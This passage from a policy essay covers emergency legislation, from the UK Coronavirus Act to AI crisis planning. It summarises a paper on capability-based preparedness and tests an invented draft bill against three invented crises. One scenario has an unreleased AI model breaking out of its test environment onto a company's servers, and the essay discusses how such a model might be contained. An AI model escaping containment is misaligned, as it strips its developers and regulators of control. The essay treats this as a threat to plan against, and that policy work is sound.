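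The bill was also easy to summarise. Hammond and Sweeney sorted its measures under four headings: finding more staff, relaxing rules, slowing the virus and managing the dead. An MP who got the bill on Thursday would have had to read about 80 pages a day to finish before Monday's debate, so most presumably voted on a summary. This fits the argument for a short core with long detail behind it, but it fits equally well with frightened legislators passing whatever the government gave them, and one example isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

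Critics won some concessions on how long the powers would last. Most of the Act was to expire after two years, though ministers could end provisions sooner or extend some by up to six months. Ministers could also suspend and revive many of the powers in the meantime, and had to report to Parliament every two months. During the Commons debate, the government added a vote every six months on whether to keep the temporary provisions. If MPs voted against keeping them, ministers had 21 days to end them, but the powers continued if Parliament couldn't meet.

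Many provisions expired as planned on March 25, 2022, a better record than that of the American surveillance powers. Ministers had already promised to repeal some of the most intrusive provisions, so there was little resistance to letting them expire.

### Preparing for more than one crisis

The Inquiry's first lesson for future emergencies, reposted in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), is that planners must anticipate several scenarios. DHSC's 2026 strategy took the same approach to legislation, promising an All Pandemic Hazards Bill by March 2027 with separate modules that ministers could select to suit the disease. The department also planned to review the draft regularly and consult Parliament on it between pandemics. The Starmer government, which made the promise, has since left office, according to a notice on the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), so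 its successor will have to decide whether to finish the bill.

Planning for AI crises is at an earlier stage. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (August 2026), Mengesha, Collins and colleagues object to the usual practice of ranking risks by likelihood and harm and preparing for those at the top. Flu topped Britain's list from 2008 to 2020, and the plans did not anticipate that people without symptoms could spread the next disease. Experts disagree about AI far more than they did about flu. Mengesha and colleagues therefore ask what a government would need to be able to do across many different crises.

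The method starts with a library of scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks, and cyberattacks. Within each class, the researchers vary three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, which gives eight combinations. They then list 65 capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing a deployed model.

For each capability in each scenario, a rater judges whether the capability applies, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. The rater also scores, from one to three, how well the capability would work and how much damage using it would do. A government can then apply its own rule to the ratings. A cautious government might choose the capabilities that help in the most scenarios without serious side effects, while another might choose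 only those that would stop a crisis outright.

A full grid of 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios has 1,820 pairs. The team had time to rate 13 of the capabilities, each at most twice, and found that:

- Governments would need to prepare 12 of the 13 in advance.
- Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once, so a single missing capability could defeat the whole response.
- The gap between what the scenarios demanded and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 36% for cyberattacks, where agencies already have some practice.
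- Getting institutions moving and acting jointly with other countries came out on top under most rules. Under the rule that counts only decisive measures, mobilising institutions qualified in just 4% of scenarios, and containing deployed models in 32%.

The researchers did the rating themselves and rightly treat the rankings as tentative, since they rest on so few judgments. The result on loss of control is still plausible, because a power to shut down an escaped model achieves nothing if nobody can find the copies, and drafters can easily grant that power without providing for the search.

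Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis now and checking which companies and allies would take part in a response. Both steps require few resources. They also want governments to revisit the scenarios at agreed points. In the 2000s, the United States drew up a similar list of 15 scenarios, 12 of them about terrorism, and planners kept using it long after the threats had changed.

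Other work they describe is narrower. RAND, a research institute, has outlined a response to loss of control over AI, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has studied AI security incidents. The British government assessed all 23 of its general response capabilities in 2026, but in its risk register it treats AI as a chronic problem rather than a possible sudden emergency.

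The method doesn't replace a bill, because it identifies what a government should be able to do but leaves out triggers, which a drafter has to include. Its four classes also don't cover a market crash caused by AI agents.

### Deciding when to open the drawer

Organisations outside government need a plan of action as well as a draft. The advice now circulating among AI policy groups is to pick the one to three crises that seem most likely, write down who will do what in the first days of each, and update the plan twice a year. The plan should name the people to call and the version of the draft to send them. Writing it can also show a group that it has never met the committee staff it would need to call.

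Deciding when to use the plan is harder. Legislators will soon ignore a group that says after every incident that it is time for emergency law, and the group may also harm others that ask for similar things. The Hugging Face breach killed nobody, and anyone who told Congress in July 2026 that it had days to act now has to justify that warning.

But people who fear looking foolish tend to wait too long, as British officials did in February 2020. It helps to separate the private steps from the public ones. Checking the draft against the news and sending sponsors an updated page risks almost no credibility, so a group can do this after quite small events. It could wait to call publicly for emergency legislation until a condition it wrote down beforehand is met. The exact condition matters less than setting it early, but it could be that an AI system has caused deaths or has shut down an essential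 service for more than a day.

### One draft, three crises

A drafter can make a small version of the grid from Mengesha and colleagues, replacing capabilities with the parts of a bill. The test below illustrates this with an invented draft and invented crises.

The draft is the rule developed so far. It includes a $100 million limit, tests before release, 72-hour reports, and an emergency power to suspend a model that helps disable an essential service.

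**A model escapes an internal test.** An unreleased model breaks out of a developer's test environment and into a software company's servers. The draft covers a developer that already sells another large model, but not a start-up that has released nothing. A covered developer must report the escape, but the Office cannot use its emergency power because no hospital or network has failed. Even if it could, the power only allows it to suspend customers' access, and an unreleased model has no customers.

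**Criminals attack with open-weight models.** In one week, gangs lock the records of forty hospitals using a free model that cost $30 million to train. Clause 1 is about this kind of harm, but the model cost too little to train to be covered, so the emergency clause doesn't apply. The Office can test the model, fail it and order the developer to withdraw it, but the gangs keep their copies. The developer can't block their accounts, because nobody needs an account to run a downloaded model. The developer also may not know about the attacks it is supposed to report.

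**Agents crash a market.** Thousands of AI agents manage cash for companies, using models from five developers. A rumour makes some of them sell, the others react to the falling prices, and a payment network stops for an afternoon. The draft covers the models but not the firms running the agents. Payments failed, but nobody attacked anything and no single model contributed much. If the Office suspended all five models, it would also cut off the firms trying to repair the damage.

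| Crisis | Scope | Trigger | Agency power | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escape from a test | Only if the developer has released another large model | Reporting yes, emergency power no | None over an unreleased model | Suspending customers' access would do nothing |
| Open-weight attacks | No, the model is too cheap | Emergency power no, but the Office can test the model | Can order the developer to withdraw it | Slows new downloads, leaves the gangs' copies |
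| Market crash | The models, but not the firms running the agents | Doubtful, since there was no attack | Doubtful for the same reason | Could make the crash worse |

The draft doesn't fully work in any of the three crises. It was written for one scenario, in which criminals use a large company's model through an account, and it fits that scenario well.

The escape is the easiest to repair, because the developer and the companies whose computers the model is using can do something about it. The drafter could add this clause:

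> If a model that cost more than $100 million to train, and that its developer has not released, uses a computer or account outside the environment set up for it, the developer shall immediately disconnect the model, preserve all records and tell the Office. The Office may order the developer, and any company whose computers the model is using, to stop running it for up to thirty days, and may renew the order while a copy is still running. The environment may not include a computer that the developer has no right to use.

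The clause now covers the start-up, and its trigger doesn't depend on harm to a hospital. The last sentence stops a developer from calling the whole internet its test environment. A stray request to an outside website would still count, but disconnecting an unreleased model doesn't inconvenience any customers, and the Office doesn't have to do anything beyond that.

Running the test again reveals another fault. Clause 5 lets the Office use its power only for the purpose in clause 1, which is to protect essential services against attacks. A developer whose model had broken into a software company could argue that the Office can't act, because the company, unlike a hospital, isn't an essential service. So clause 1 must also change, by adding "and the public against AI models that escape their developers' control". Because this changes the core, a sponsor who memorized the old page needs to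 be told before the next crisis.

The new clause doesn't help with the other two cases. For open-weight attacks, the draft would need to give hospitals help restoring their systems, require them to report attacks themselves, and perhaps let the Office stop hosting companies from running the model for suspects. The drafter could keep these measures in a separate module, since they involve different people and will draw different opponents. Financial regulators should handle the market crash, since they already know how to halt trading. A page written for them, covering firms that run AI agents, would work better than stretching the word "attack" to include a crash.
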